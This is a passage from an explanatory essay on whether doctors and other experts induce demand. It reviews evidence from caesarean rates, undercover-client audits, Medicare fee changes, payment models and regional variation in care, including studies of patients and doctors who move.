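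Johnson and Rehavi (2015) reduced this problem by comparing mothers who were physicians with similar mothers who were not. The physicians were about 10% less likely to have a caesarean, and only a quarter of the gap arose because they went to different providers. The study also compared hospitals owned by health maintenance organisations with other hospitals. These organisations both insure patients and provide their care, so they have less financial reason to perform an expensive operation. Hospitals' financial incentives affected the treatment of other mothers but had little effect on the treatment of physicians.

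A dislike of having caesareans themselves would lead physicians to have fewer of them everywhere, but it wouldn't explain why the hospital's incentives only mattered for other women. The physicians also had better health outcomes, so having fewer operations doesn't seem to have harmed them. Obstetricians may still treat a colleague differently for other reasons, for instance because she is more likely to notice a mistake. Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), in *The Economics of Credence Goods – a Survey of Recent Lab and Field Experiments*, mention that the chance of a caesarean also depends on whether the woman has a lawyer in the family. A lawyer presumably knows little about childbirth, so obstetricians may be responding to the risk of a lawsuit.

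To avoid comparing different kinds of people, Janet Currie, Wanchuan Lin and Wei Zhang sent fake patients to doctors in China, where, as Johnson describes it, doctors had a financial incentive to prescribe medication. Some of the patients said something to show that they knew when such medication was appropriate. Doctors prescribed 25% more often to those who didn't.

Differences in health or income can't explain this gap, because the researchers controlled what the patients presented. But a doctor might take a remark about appropriate prescribing as a hint that the patient would rather not have the drug. If so, the doctor was respecting a preference, and the patients who said nothing may have got what the doctor thought they wanted.

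### Undercover clients

The Chinese study is one of several in which researchers send out clients whose true needs they already know. Gottschalk and colleagues sent one patient with one x-ray to 180 Swiss dentists to see how often dentists give bad advice and how much it would cost. They also varied how well informed the patient seemed, but this made no significant difference to how often dentists recommended unnecessary treatment. Their study therefore can't fully separate greed from error.

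Kerschbamer and Sutter describe an experiment they and their colleagues ran in Athens, in which the client's apparent knowledge did make a difference. Taxi rides are convenient to study because the driver knows more than a stranger does, and a satellite tracker can record exactly what the passenger received. The researchers took 348 rides on 16 routes. They travelled in threes, taking separate taxis from the same stand to the same destination within minutes of each other, so that all three had the same traffic and weather.

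One passenger named the destination in Greek. The second also spoke Greek, but asked whether the driver knew the place and added that he was not familiar with the city. The third said the same as the second, but in English. Taxi tariffs are the same throughout Greece, so a driver could expect a Greek from out of town to know the price but not the route.

| Passenger | Appears to know the route | Appears to know the tariff | Detours | Overcharged |
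|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Greek | yes | yes | shortest | 6% (all Greek passengers) |
| Greek from elsewhere | no | yes | longer | 6% (all Greek passengers) |
| Foreigner | no | no | longer | 23% |

The drivers cheated where the passenger seemed least able to notice. Both kinds of stranger got significantly longer detours than the locals, and the two groups' detours did not differ significantly in length. The detours made up about 5% of the average 13-kilometre trip and cost less than a euro. Overcharging added about 3 euros when it happened, and drivers did it mostly to foreigners.

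This is better evidence about motive than the dental study gives. A driver who misjudged the traffic would do so just as often with local passengers. Hostility to foreigners can't explain the detours either, because Greeks from out of town were taken on them too. It might explain some of the overcharging, since the passengers who seemed not to know the tariff were all foreigners. Kerschbamer and Sutter acknowledge they can't rule this out.

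The drivers charged 77% of the foreigners correctly, even though they kept every extra euro and were unlikely to see these passengers again.

In another example, from car repairs, Alexander Rasch and Christian Waibel used the German Automobile Association's data on 134 garages to check whether each garage had charged for a repair it hadn't done. Only 4.5% had. Kerschbamer and Sutter report that this was less common where there were many competitors nearby, but more common among garages in financial trouble. The link with financial trouble resembles the income effect in models of doctors, but it concerns overcharging, and a garage can bill for work it never did without persuading the customer to want anything.

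Researchers have also sent undercover clients to financial advisers. The method is hard to extend to serious medicine, because a healthy actor can collect a prescription or an estimate but can't have a heart operation. It also mostly records how experts treat a stranger on a first visit. They may treat a long-term client better because they hope to keep the client, or worse because they have learned how much the client will believe.

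### The sceptics' case

Sceptics have complained that the theory of induced demand is too flexible to be proved wrong. If fees fall when more doctors arrive, ordinary competition explains it, but a supporter of the theory can say that the doctors induced demand and that fees would otherwise have fallen further. If fees rise, inducement is only one of the possible explanations. Wilensky and Rossiter describe another from Mark Pauly and Mark Satterthwaite, who argued that patients in a town with many doctors find it harder to share information about any one of them, so each doctor can charge more. Gaynor cites Uwe Reinhardt's observation that just about any pattern in this kind of data is consistent with inducement.

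Green (1978), in *Physician-Induced Demand for Medical Care*, compared the search for induced demand to "tracking the abominable snowman", but derived a testable prediction. If doctors set their own fees but can't shift demand, they should respond in the same way to having more patients each as to having richer patients, because either change simply raises demand for their services. So if the number of patients per doctor affects fees twice as much as patients' income does, it should also affect workload twice as much.

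The model without inducement predicts that the ratio of the two effects should be the same for fees and workload, but Green's estimates for American states were about 0.15 for fees and about −5 for workload. These estimates were so imprecise that he could not reject the hypothesis that the true ratios were equal, and so he could not reject the model. The prediction also depends on an assumption about the shape of the demand curve. A test this imprecise could easily miss induced demand, so the result is not evidence that doctors don't induce it.

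Johnson points out that studies of doctor numbers can also miss inducement because they can only detect doctors who induce more demand when they become poorer.

Gaynor also took seriously the finding that doctors' families use more care. He cited a 1990 study by Donald Kenkel in which people who knew more about symptoms were more likely to see a doctor, while poorly informed people tended to underestimate what medical care could do for them. Gaynor suggested that doctors may have trouble persuading patients to use *enough* care. This may well be true of people who never make an appointment, but it doesn't show what happens to those who do.

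The best reply to the sceptics is that some results are hard to explain without inducement. Johnson notes that a profit-seeking doctor with fully informed patients might still switch to better-paid treatments when fees change, so such a switch doesn't show whether inducement occurred. But such a doctor would have no reason to treat informed and uninformed patients differently, or to provide more care after losing income. The Chinese audit and the caesarean study found that doctors did treat informed and uninformed patients differently, and Gruber and Owings found that obstetricians provided more care when falling birth rates cut their incomes.

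In 1994, Gaynor asked for data on individual encounters between doctors and patients, and undercover patients have since provided some. He also complained that economists knew relatively little about the size of the problem, which is still largely true. The 10% gap in caesareans and the 25% gap in prescriptions are estimates for particular services in particular places and can't be added up into a share of all medical care.

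## What do doctors do when their fees or incomes change?

American birth rates fell between 1970 and 1982, leaving obstetricians with fewer babies to deliver. They could make up some of the lost income by recommending caesareans to more women, because a caesarean paid better than a vaginal delivery. In *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Section Delivery*, Gruber and Owings (1996) checked whether caesareans became more common as fertility fell.

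Obstetricians performed slightly more caesareans when falling fertility reduced their incomes. A 10% fall in fertility was associated with a rise of about 0.6 percentage points in the chance of a caesarean. By Johnson's account, obstetricians recovered roughly a tenth of their lost income this way, so one who lost $20,000 would have got back about $2,000. They may also have recovered income in ways that don't show in the caesarean rate.

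This test avoids several problems with counting doctors. The obstetricians had lost patients because of a national trend, so it matters less that doctors tend to settle where demand is high. Shorter journeys to a doctor are also an unlikely explanation, since a woman in labour needs one either way. Because the obstetricians lost income through fewer births, not lower fees, the result is fairly direct evidence of an income effect.

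The pattern didn't hold between 1989 and 1996, when fertility fell by another 10% and the caesarean rate fell by 13%. One possible reason is the spread of managed care, in which insurers supervise treatment more closely and may remove the doctor's financial reason to prefer a caesarean.

### Fee cuts that raised volume

Most of the other evidence comes from changes in the fees paid by Medicare, the American public insurance for people over 65. Medicare patients make up a large part of many doctors' practices, so a fee cut can cost these doctors a lot of money.

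In 1976 Medicare changed its fees in Colorado, lowering them in the Denver area and raising them in the surrounding areas. Thomas Rice compared the two areas and found that a 10% fee cut led to 6.1% more medical services and 2.7% more surgery. A 10% cut would therefore have saved Medicare only about 4.5% on medical services (0.9 × 1.061 = 0.955) and 7.6% on surgery. Johnson points out that patients' share of the bill may have changed at the same time, and that Rice had too few years of data to tell whether trends in the two areas already differed.

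Winnie Yip's study of heart surgeons is more convincing. When Medicare cut their fees, they operated more on both Medicare and privately insured patients, and on average recouped 70% of the income they had lost. The surgeons who lost the most income increased their volume the most. A pure substitution effect would have increased operations on private patients but reduced operations on Medicare patients.

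But doctors didn't respond this way to every cut. Medicare's actuaries, in HCFA's *Physician Volume & Intensity Response Memorandum* (1998), summarise Yip's earlier dissertation on doctors in New York and Washington. She found that after a fee cut, doctors did far more bypass operations and billed more for the other services that go with them, but she found no significant response for ten other procedures whose fees Medicare had also cut.

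Mireille Jacobson and colleagues studied a 2005 cut in Medicare's payments for outpatient chemotherapy drugs. After the cut, doctors gave more chemotherapy and switched towards drugs whose fees had fallen less. The income effect seems to have determined how much chemotherapy they gave, and the substitution effect which drugs they chose.

*Physician Induced Demand and Financial Incentives* describes two ways doctors responded to a large fee reform. They provided more of the services that had become better paid, and they held more consultations, especially if they had lost a lot of revenue. The extra volume accounted for most of the change in total costs, while switching between services contributed little.

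### What a 50% offset means

Until 1998, Medicare's actuaries estimated the savings from fee cuts by assuming a 50% volume offset, meaning that doctors would recover half of the lost revenue by providing more services or more expensive ones. In HCFA's example, a fee cut reduces a practice's Medicare revenue from $10,000 to $9,000. The practice then recovers $500, so Medicare pays $9,500.

The practice has to increase its volume by 5.6% to get from $9,000 to $9,500, so a 50% offset doesn't require a dramatic change in behaviour. The actuaries complained that people often misread the assumption as a 50% cut in payment rates.

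They also used two real practices to show how doctors recover lost revenue. In one, an orthopaedic surgeon in Illinois faced a 23% fall in prices between 1994 and 1996. The surgeon performed only a few more operations (34 instead of 29), but billed for 83 visits instead of 45. Revenue fell by 13%, so the practice recovered a little over two-fifths of the loss.

An eye practice in North Dakota faced a 17% price cut but lost only 4% of its revenue. It saw its patients only slightly more often, and billed very differently for seeing them:

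| Office visits at the eye practice | 1994 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| All visits | 1,097 | 1,182 |
| Returning patients, top rate ($73.44 in 1994) | 129 | 595 |
| Returning patients, middle rate ($29.30 in 1994) | 439 | 210 |
| Revenue from all visits | $38,099 | $69,773 |

The actuaries call this upcoding. Some of these patients may have needed longer examinations. But if the doctors were doing the same work as before under a better-paid code, they were overcharging rather than inducing demand. An offset measured in dollars can't show which of these happened.

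It also can't distinguish doctors' choices from patients'. When Medicare pays less for a visit, the patient's share of the bill falls too, so the patient may want more visits. The actuaries said this didn't matter for their purposes, because they only needed the total.

### Have offsets shrunk?

Earlier estimates of the offset varied. Sandra Christensen, using data from Colorado in the 1970s, put it at about 50%. A commission that advised Congress on Medicare fees estimated it at 30% to 40% for cuts in the late 1980s and 36% for 1991 and 1992. Nguyen and Derrick estimated about 40% for a cut in 1990, though Johnson notes that the response was significant only among the 20% of doctors whose prices fell most.

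HCFA's actuaries made their own estimate from a 5% sample of physicians from 1994 to 1996, grouped by area and specialty. They found an offset of 31% for price cuts and no clear response to price increases, and recommended using 30% from then on. They thought the offset might have fallen because Medicare introduced a national fee schedule in 1992, but accepted that the decline might be due to chance.

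The difference between their estimate and the old 50% could well be due to chance. Their standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 11% to 51%, which includes the old figure as well as much smaller offsets. Their model also explained only about 6% of the variation in volume. A later estimate, from Medicare doctors' office visits between 2012 and 2017, is 27% to 33%, which doesn't suggest that the offset kept shrinking.

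### Fee changes that moved volume the same way

Other studies found that doctors provide more of a service when its price goes up, as sellers in an ordinary market do. Johnson reports that Gruber, Kim and Mayzlin found that a 10% higher fee led to 8.4% more caesareans under Medicaid. The effect may be smaller. *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Delivery*, a replication using the same data, attributes much of it to coincidental trends and restores some births that the original analysis had left out by mistake. After these corrections, the caesarean rate rises by about one percentage point for every extra $1,000.

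*Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?* (Clemens and Gottlieb, 2014) presents the largest challenge to the volume offset. Medicare adjusts its fees for local costs such as rent and wages. In 1997 it merged its 210 payment areas into 89, and the new boundaries changed doctors' fees in many counties, mostly raising them in rural areas and lowering them in cities.

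Clemens and Gottlieb found that a 2% higher fee led to 3% more care. The response was largest for elective procedures such as cataract surgery, and very small for dialysis and cancer procedures. Doctors didn't provide many more services in total, but the average service became more intensive.

The choice between these findings makes a large difference to a budget. Suppose Medicare spends $10,000 on some services and cuts the fee by 10%:

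| How doctors respond | Change in volume | Medicare pays | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response | none | $9,000 | $1,000 |
| 30% offset | +3.3% | $9,300 | $700 |
| 50% offset | +5.6% | $9,500 | $500 |
| As Clemens and Gottlieb found | −15% | $7,650 | $2,350 |

The last row assumes that their result, which comes from differences between areas, would also apply to a cut everywhere.

A response like this raises doubts about the purpose of the extra care, though it doesn't prove inducement. Clemens and Gottlieb found that higher fees brought more care for patients with heart disease, but no significant change in deaths, hospital stays or heart attacks. Their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

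### Why the results conflict

How doctors respond to a fee cut depends partly on how much of their income is at stake. *Lower Medicaid Fees Lead to Fewer Cesarean Births*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the Medicaid study, explains that some doctors specialise in Medicare patients, whereas Medicaid patients are a smaller part of a doctor's practice, so a Medicaid fee cut has a weaker income effect. Yip's finding that the hardest-hit surgeons responded most fits this explanation well.

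However, it doesn't explain why Rice got the opposite answer from Clemens and Gottlieb. Both studies looked at a redrawing of Medicare payment areas that lowered fees in cities and raised them elsewhere.

One difference is that Clemens and Gottlieb allowed for city and country changing at different rates, which Rice couldn't do properly. If medical care was already growing faster in Denver, Rice would have mistaken that growth for a response to the fee cut. Another difference is time, which matters because a doctor can book extra visits next month but will buy a scanner only if the higher fee seems likely to last. Clemens and Gottlieb found that responses built up over several years, and found modest evidence that higher fees encouraged non-radiologists to acquire MRI machines. Over a long enough period, such investment could outweigh the income effect. Their result seems the better guide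 to a lasting change in fees across a whole region, but it doesn't overturn Yip's evidence about surgeons who lost a large part of their income.

Doctors may also provide more care after a fee cut out of kindness. Chen and Lakdawalla (2016), in *Saving Lives or Saving Money?*, start with a patient who pays the full price and a doctor who chooses the amount of care X to maximise

(1 − α)(pX − c(X)) + α(vF(X) − pX)

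The first part is the doctor's profit at price p, with c(X) as the cost of providing the care. The second is the patient's benefit, the value v of the health F(X) that the care produces, minus the bill. α is the weight the doctor gives to the patient. The doctor stops where

αvF′(X) − (1 − α)c′(X) + (1 − 2α)p = 0

The price appears only in the last term. If it rises by a dollar, the doctor earns a dollar more per service, weighted by 1 − α, and the patient pays a dollar more, weighted by α. If α is above one half, the patient's loss outweighs the doctor's gain, so the doctor provides less care when the price rises and more when it falls. In the data, this would look much like a volume offset, even though the doctor isn't inducing demand.

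The theory predicts that the same doctor will respond differently to rich and poor patients. Chen and Lakdawalla tested this with the 1997 merger and another Medicare fee change in 1999. A 10% fee increase raised care by about 11% for patients in the highest socioeconomic tenth, but by only 6% for those in the lowest. This suggests that concern about patients' bills holds doctors back. But care rose with fees even among the poorest patients, so this concern alone probably can't explain an offset of 30% or 50%. Medicare patients also pay only a small part of the price. Clemens and Gottlieb put it at about 16% in 2003, including what supplementary private insurance pays.

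A fee change can also affect a doctor who doesn't decide how much care patients get. A radiologist who reads scans for other doctors can't easily order more of them to make up for a lower fee, and the doctors who order the scans lose nothing when the radiologist's fee falls. Cutting that fee should therefore do little to prevent unnecessary scans.

The incentive is different when the doctor who orders a scan also reads it and collects the fee. This happens with nearly half of scans in American doctors' offices, according to AuntMinnie's radiology news report *Self-interpreting by ordering clinicians tied to low-value imaging*. In the research it covers, clinicians who read all their own scans had 188% higher odds of ordering one. Some of that gap may exist because doctors who see more patients in need of scans also learn to read them.

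### Salary, capitation and fee-for-service

If fees for each service encourage unnecessary care, salaried doctors should provide less of it. The American military allows a comparison because it treats some patients in its own hospitals, where surgeons are salaried, and pays private surgeons per operation to treat others.

*Surgical Low-Value Care Between Fee-For-Service and Salaried Health Care Systems* (Schoenfeld, Holly and colleagues, 2025) examined 304,908 shoulder, knee, wrist and ankle operations from 2016 to 2023. It counted an operation as low-value if the surgeon did no other procedure on the same joint and the patient was above a certain age, usually 40. By this measure, 35% of the private operations were low-value, compared with 20% of those in military hospitals.

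Much of this gap comes from differences between the patients. Based on the raw percentages, the odds of an operation being low-value were about 2.2 times as high in the private sector. This fell to 1.41 times after Schoenfeld and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, rank, illness and region.

They also analyzed each operation separately among patients who weren't on active duty, since soldiers may have different reasons for surgery. In this group, the odds of low-value rotator cuff repair, a shoulder operation, were about twice as high in the private sector. But for partial meniscectomy, in which the surgeon trims torn cartilage in the knee, the private odds were only 0.55 times those in military hospitals after adjustment, and for ankle arthroscopy they were 0.60 times. Meniscectomy made up more than half of all the low-value operations in the study. Salaried surgeons evidently also have reasons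 other than fees to perform low-value operations.

The study compares shares of operations, so it also can't show how many patients in each system did not have surgery. If salaried surgeons turn away more patients of every kind, they could perform fewer low-value operations even if the share of such operations stayed the same.

A Canadian comparison does start with patients. *Physician payment models and cardiac imaging in patients at low cardiovascular risk* (Ogundeji, Quinn and colleagues, 2025) followed 398,095 people in Alberta who saw a specialist about a possible heart problem but had no known heart disease or major risk factors. The table shows the share who had a heart scan or stress test.

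| Specialist | Salary | Fee-for-service |
|---|---|---|
| Internal medicine | 4.4% | 21.4% |
| Cardiology | 18.6% | 73.3% |

After adjustment for differences in patients, doctors and location, patients of salaried cardiologists had about a quarter the odds of getting a test that patients of fee-for-service cardiologists had. Doctors who like testing might choose fee-for-service, but they didn't all have a free choice, because Alberta has few salaried posts and some doctors who wanted one couldn't get it. A more serious problem is that the researchers didn't know the patients' symptoms, and salaried posts are more common in teaching hospitals, which may see different cases. Some fee-for-service doctors also earn money by interpreting the tests or own a share of the clinic, so the gap doesn't only reflect how they charge for consultations.

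Prostate cancer scans show a similar pattern. *Association Between Guideline-Discordant Prostate Cancer Imaging Rates and Health Care Service* reports that, among 98,867 American men with the disease, those under Medicare had more scans that went against guidelines than those who used only the veterans' health system.

Capitation gives doctors an incentive to provide less care. In one comparison of specialists that controlled for patients' choice of insurance plan, surgery rates were 78% higher under fee-for-service than under capitation. Johnson also cites studies in which doctors who received a salary, or bonuses tied to how much care they provided, did less when they had an incentive to. The danger is undertreatment, which wouldn't show up in the military and Alberta comparisons because they only count care that patients probably didn't need.

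### Medicare's 2026 "efficiency adjustment"

Medicare calculates a fee by multiplying a national dollar amount by a score for the service and an adjustment for local costs. Part of the score represents the doctor's work. For 2026, Medicare cut this part by 2.5% for services it doesn't value by time, reasoning that doctors get faster at them with practice. It had relied on surveys run by the American Medical Association to estimate how long procedures take. *2026 MPFS FR Detailed Summary* lists Medicare's concerns about these surveys, including their low response rate.

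Few doctors will see this as a fee cut, because the national dollar amount for most of them rose by 3.26% to $33.40 (Association of American Medical Colleges, *CMS releases CY 2026 PFS and QPP final rule*). The work part of an affected fee still rises by about 0.7% (1.0326 × 0.975 = 1.007), while the work part of the fee for a service valued by time rises by the full 3.26%. The adjustment mainly changes relative prices, so the substitution effect should matter more than the income effect, and doctors should shift slightly towards time-based services.

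Medicare plans to repeat the adjustment periodically, and repeated cuts could add up to a real loss of income for doctors who mostly do procedures. Doctors' costs are also projected to rise by 2.2% in 2026, according to the *Report To Congress* (2026) from MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare. MedPAC also observes that past fee increases haven't kept up with costs, yet the volume and intensity of services per patient have grown. Either a volume offset or new treatments would produce this pattern.

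A full year of claims isn't yet available to measure the adjustment's effect. AuntMinnie's *Imaging societies sound off on CMS MPFS final rule for 2026* reports Medicare's estimates of the new fee schedule's impact, which range from a 2% loss for radiology to a 2% gain for interventional radiology, in which doctors use imaging to guide procedures. Radiologists who only read scans ordered by other doctors will have little chance to make up the loss with extra volume.

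## Why do similar patients get more care in some places than in others?

Around 1959 Milton Roemer, an American health services researcher, studied a hospital that had added beds and found that patients soon filled them. His observation became known as Roemer's law: where people have health insurance, a built bed is a filled bed. Insurance matters because the law applies when a third party is practically certain to pay, as the blog Healthcare Economist explains. Roemer also found that regions with more beds per head had more admissions and longer stays.

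Roemer's law is an exaggeration. Ganfyd's *Roemer's Law*, an entry in a medical wiki, cites an estimate that 10% more beds per head raised hospital use among Medicare patients by about 4% in 1989. If that is right, new beds lead to more hospital care, but the average bed is also empty more often. Healthcare Design's *More Support For Fewer Heads In Beds* describes a later test, based on more than a million admissions in Michigan, that also found more hospitalisation where more beds were available.

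*A Built Bed Is a Filled Bed* (1989), a Dutch study, notes that most of the support for the law comes from regional totals. These totals have the same weakness as counts of doctors per head, because hospitals may have expanded where more people were ill. Regions with few beds may also send patients home too early for lack of room, in which case patients elsewhere need the extra care they get.

Wennberg and Gittelsohn (1973), in *Small Area Variations in Health Care Delivery*, compared neighbouring communities in Vermont, a small rural state whose people were much alike. According to *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care*, a history of the research that followed, the two researchers expected to find places with too little care. Instead they found large differences in hospital admissions, operations and spending per head that didn't seem to reflect what people needed. In Kent Stater's *Discovering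 the epidemic of overtreatment*, a colleague of John Wennberg's recalls that children in Morrisville were more than ten times as likely to have their tonsils removed as children in Middlebury.

Wennberg later found a similar pattern in Maine. Tonsillectomies cost 85 cents per resident in communities where few children had the operation and $4.55 where it was common, according to the magazine Dartmouth Medicine. He calculated that tonsillectomies would cost less than $200 million a year nationwide at the low rate and nearly $1 billion at the high rate.

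Researchers call these local differences in care small-area variation. Wennberg and Gittelsohn thought the variation reflected uncertainty about how well different services and amounts of care worked.

### Wennberg's three categories

Wennberg later divided care into three categories, because a difference between two towns means something different in each.

Effective care has benefits that far outweigh its risks, so nearly everyone who needs it should get it. If 90% of eligible patients get such a treatment in one town and 60% in another, the second town underuses it.

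Preference-sensitive care involves a choice between accepted treatments. The Dartmouth Atlas Project's *Preference-Sensitive Care* gives the example of early breast cancer, where there is good evidence on how the options affect survival, but the choice still depends on what the patient values. No single treatment rate is therefore right for every town. Patients risk getting the treatment their doctor prefers instead of the one they would have chosen.

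Supply-sensitive care, such as hospital admissions for chronic illness, varies in frequency with the local supply of beds, specialists and equipment. Wennberg thought its main problem was overuse. In *Variation in Use of Medicare Services Among Regions* (2005), he argued that effective care accounts for only a small part of Medicare spending and that most goes to preference-sensitive and supply-sensitive care.

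Almost everyone with a broken hip goes to hospital, and The Incidental Economist's *Supply sensitive care* reports that admission rates for hip fractures are similar across 306 American regions, however many hospital beds they have. But for conditions that don't require surgery, more than half of the variation in admissions is associated with the number of beds. This difference fits the idea that beds affect admissions only when doctors can choose whether to admit a patient. It could also arise if people in regions with many beds have more heart or lung disease.

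### How capacity raises use without anyone intending it

Suppose a cardiologist has 1,000 patients with chronic heart disease and time for 3,000 appointments a year, enough to see each patient every four months. If a second cardiologist takes half of the patients, each doctor can see them every two months. Both may book patients into the next free appointment, and if no study has shown how often a stable patient should come back, neither has an obvious reason to think two months is too soon. The number of visits then doubles, which gives the doctors more chances to find something that needs a test.

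Empty beds can have a similar effect on admissions. *Medical care epidemiology and unwarranted variation* gives the example of a patient with worsening heart failure, whom the doctor can either admit or treat more intensively and monitor at home. When the hospital is nearly full, the doctor has to save the beds for the sickest patients, but when a third of the beds are empty, admission seems the safer choice for milder cases too.

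Extra visits and admissions like these aren't supplier-induced demand if the doctor believes they are best for the patient, but admitting someone just to fill a bed would be. A regional total looks the same in both cases. The remedy may differ, however, because even doctors who earn nothing from an extra admission could fill the beds. In that case, closing some beds might reduce admissions more than changing how doctors are paid.

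Money can still matter earlier, when a hospital decides whether to expand. An administrator who expects insurers to pay for every stay has good reason to build, even if no doctor thinks about the hospital's income when admitting a patient.

### Did high-spending regions have better outcomes?

In 2010 Medicare spent $14,423 on the average patient in Miami and $7,819 in Minneapolis, after adjusting for age, sex and race. The Texas cities of McAllen and El Paso are demographically similar, but Medicare spent $13,648 per patient in McAllen and $8,714 in El Paso. These figures come from *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care* (Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams, 2016).

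In 2003, Elliott Fisher and colleagues at Dartmouth found that Medicare patients in high-spending regions got more care but did not have better health outcomes and were no more satisfied. The Congressional Budget Office reached a similar conclusion in 2008. It also noted that more intensive treatment seemed to help some types of patients and harm others, and these effects can cancel out in an average.

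Critics replied that patients in high-spending regions may be sicker. If so, equal survival could mean that the extra care was working, since these patients would otherwise have died sooner. Louise Sheiner argued in 2014 that differences between patients may explain most or all of the variation in spending.

Adjusting for illness is hard because researchers usually measure it from the diagnoses in insurance claims. Finkelstein and colleagues point out that high blood pressure typically appears in a patient's claims only if the patient sees a doctor who bills for treating it. People in a region where everyone sees more doctors will therefore look sicker than equally healthy people elsewhere. They estimated that about half of the regional variation in measured health is this kind of error. Before they corrected for it, differences in health seemed to explain between 44% and 79% of the gap in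 use between high- and low-use regions, depending on the measure. After the correction, this fell to between 22% and 37%.

Medicare's fees vary with local costs, so regional differences in its spending partly reflect prices. Finkelstein and colleagues adjusted for these price differences, and their main conclusions were the same with or without the adjustment. Private insurers' prices vary much more from place to place, so patients don't necessarily get the most care in the regions where those insurers spend the most.

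### Following patients who move

Finkelstein and colleagues avoided having to measure illness by following patients who moved. Suppose a woman moves from Miami to Minneapolis. If Miami's high use of care is entirely due to its doctors and hospitals, her use should fall to the Minneapolis level as soon as she arrives. If it is entirely due to sicker or more demanding patients, her use should stay the same, because she takes her health and preferences with her.

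They modelled the logarithm of patient i's use of care in year t as

y = α_i + γ_j + τ_t + βx + ε

Here α_i is the patient's own tendency to use care, γ_j is the effect of living in region j, τ_t captures national changes over time, x includes age and the number of years before or after the move, and ε is everything else. The share of the gap between regions j and k that is due to place is

(γ_j − γ_k) / (ȳ_j − ȳ_k)

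where ȳ is a region's average of y. The rest is due to patients.

The study covered Medicare patients over 65 between 1998 and 2008, including about half a million who moved. In the year of the move, their use of care changed by about half the difference between their old and new regions, then stayed almost flat for up to nine years. Patients accounted for 47% of the gap between high- and low-use regions, and place accounted for 53%.

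The split between patients and place varied from one comparison to another. A typical Miami patient used about 1.95 times as much care as one in Minneapolis, and patients accounted for only 30% of that gap. Because the model uses logarithms, the two effects multiply. Living in Miami raised use by a factor of about 1.59, and the characteristics of its residents raised it by a factor of about 1.22.

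The method would overstate the effect of place if people moved to high-use regions because they had just fallen ill. Their use of care would then rise sharply after the move and fall back later, but it didn't. In a separate survey, older Americans most often said they had moved to be near their children (31%), while 13% mentioned health problems or services. Habits picked up in the old region don't seem to explain the patients' share either, since people would then adapt gradually to the new region, and they didn't. But the study can't rule out habits formed much earlier in life, so some of what looks like patients' demand may come from doctors they saw decades ago.

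Patients mattered most for care that they can seek out themselves:

| Type of care | Share of the regional gap due to patients |
|---|---|
| Any emergency room visit | 71% |
| Preventive care | 61% |
| Any visit to a primary care doctor | 45% |
| Inpatient hospital care | 24% |
| Imaging tests | 14% |
| Diagnostic tests | 9% |

The 47% is also misleading about how much money is involved. On a log scale, a rise from $100 to $200 counts the same as a rise from $10,000 to $20,000, so people who use little care have a large effect on the result. When Finkelstein and colleagues converted their results back into amounts of care, they found that giving every region the same mix of patients would reduce the gap by only 27%, while removing the effects of place would reduce it by 72%.

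### Following doctors who move

A patient who moves gets new doctors and a new hospital at the same time, so this design can't separate their effects. *Geographic Variation in Healthcare Utilization* (Badinski, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2024) therefore also followed about 75,000 doctors who moved. A doctor who moves has new patients and a new hospital but may keep the same habits. After the move, the amount of care these doctors provided per patient shifted only about 40% of the way towards the new region's average.

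Using Medicare data from 1998 to 2013, Badinski and colleagues divided the gap between high- and low-use regions as follows:

| Source of the gap | All care | Primary care | Cardiology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 46% | 51% | 13% |
| Doctors | 35% | 19% | 3% |
| Other features of the place | 13% | 26% | 82% |
| Which patients see which doctors | 6% | 4% | 2% |

For all care, the doctors' 35% is made up of 20 percentage points from differences in practice style among doctors of the same specialty and 15 from the mix of specialties. Regions with many specialists use more care partly because specialists provide more of it per patient. Practice style may reflect doctors' beliefs or skill as well as money, so the 35% is not an estimate of induced demand.

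The estimate of doctors' share may also be too low. The model assumes that doctors don't affect how many other doctors a patient sees, although they often refer patients to colleagues. If doctors were responsible for the whole effect of place on the number of doctors seen, their share would rise to 68%.

The 13% for other features of the place, which include hospital capacity, combines two larger effects that partly cancel out, so it leaves more room for Roemer's law than it seems to. Differences in how many doctors patients see because of where they live account for 32% of the gap, while differences in how much care the place adds per doctor reduce it by 20%. (The figures are rounded.) Some of the doctors' share comes from specialists, who are also part of the local supply of care.

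Capacity seems especially important in cardiology. Badinski and colleagues suggest that cardiologists depend heavily on equipment, such as facilities for threading a catheter into the heart. A cardiologist who moves to a hospital without them will have to practise differently.

Newer studies from Germany and Japan don't follow patients who move, so they can't separate the effect of the patient from the effect of the place in the same way. *Regional variation in healthcare utilization among patients with depression in Germany* attributes 0.3% to 2% of the differences in healthcare use between patients to the region where they live. Regional gaps can still be large, because individuals differ far more than regional averages do. In the American data, annual use had a standard deviation of about $10,000 between patients and $779 between regions, so region accounts for roughly 0.6% of the variance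 (779² / 10,000²).

In Japan, the share of people using home-based long-term care ranged from 2.6% to 18.9% across municipalities. In *Geographic variation and factors associated with home-based long-term care utilization*, local characteristics could explain 71% of this variation, but these included both people's needs and the services available.

### How much of the difference is waste?

Dartmouth researchers Wennberg, Brownlee and colleagues (2008) argued in *Agenda for Change* that dealing with regional variation would make it possible to cover uninsured Americans without a major increase in health spending. The Lourie Memorial Lecture Policy Brief, also from Dartmouth, maintains that illness, patients' preferences and medical science don't explain much of the variation.

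The mover studies contradict the second claim, since patients account for nearly half of the gap when the gap is measured in logarithms. The studies also imply a limit on what reform could save. A typical patient in a high-use region used about 33% more care than one in a low-use region. If the high-use regions kept their patients but otherwise became like the low-use ones, the typical patient's use in the high-use regions would fall by about 14%. That would be a large saving, but more than a third of the gap would remain.

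Not all of that 14% would be waste, either. Finkelstein and colleagues found larger place effects where hospitals had more beds and where more cardiologists favoured aggressive treatment, but also where people were sicker. Regions with many sick people may have built more hospitals and attracted more specialists because they needed them. If so, cutting their care to the level of a healthier region could do harm.

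But regional comparisons don't reveal waste that is equally common everywhere. If doctors in both Miami and Minneapolis order the same needless scan for every patient, it adds nothing to the gap between the two cities. Patients' demand can be wasteful too, as when people ask for tests because they overestimate the benefits. The shares show how much use might change if patients or doctors were different, but researchers have to examine what the care does for patients to find out how much of it is unnecessary.

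## Do experts over-recommend even without a financial reason?

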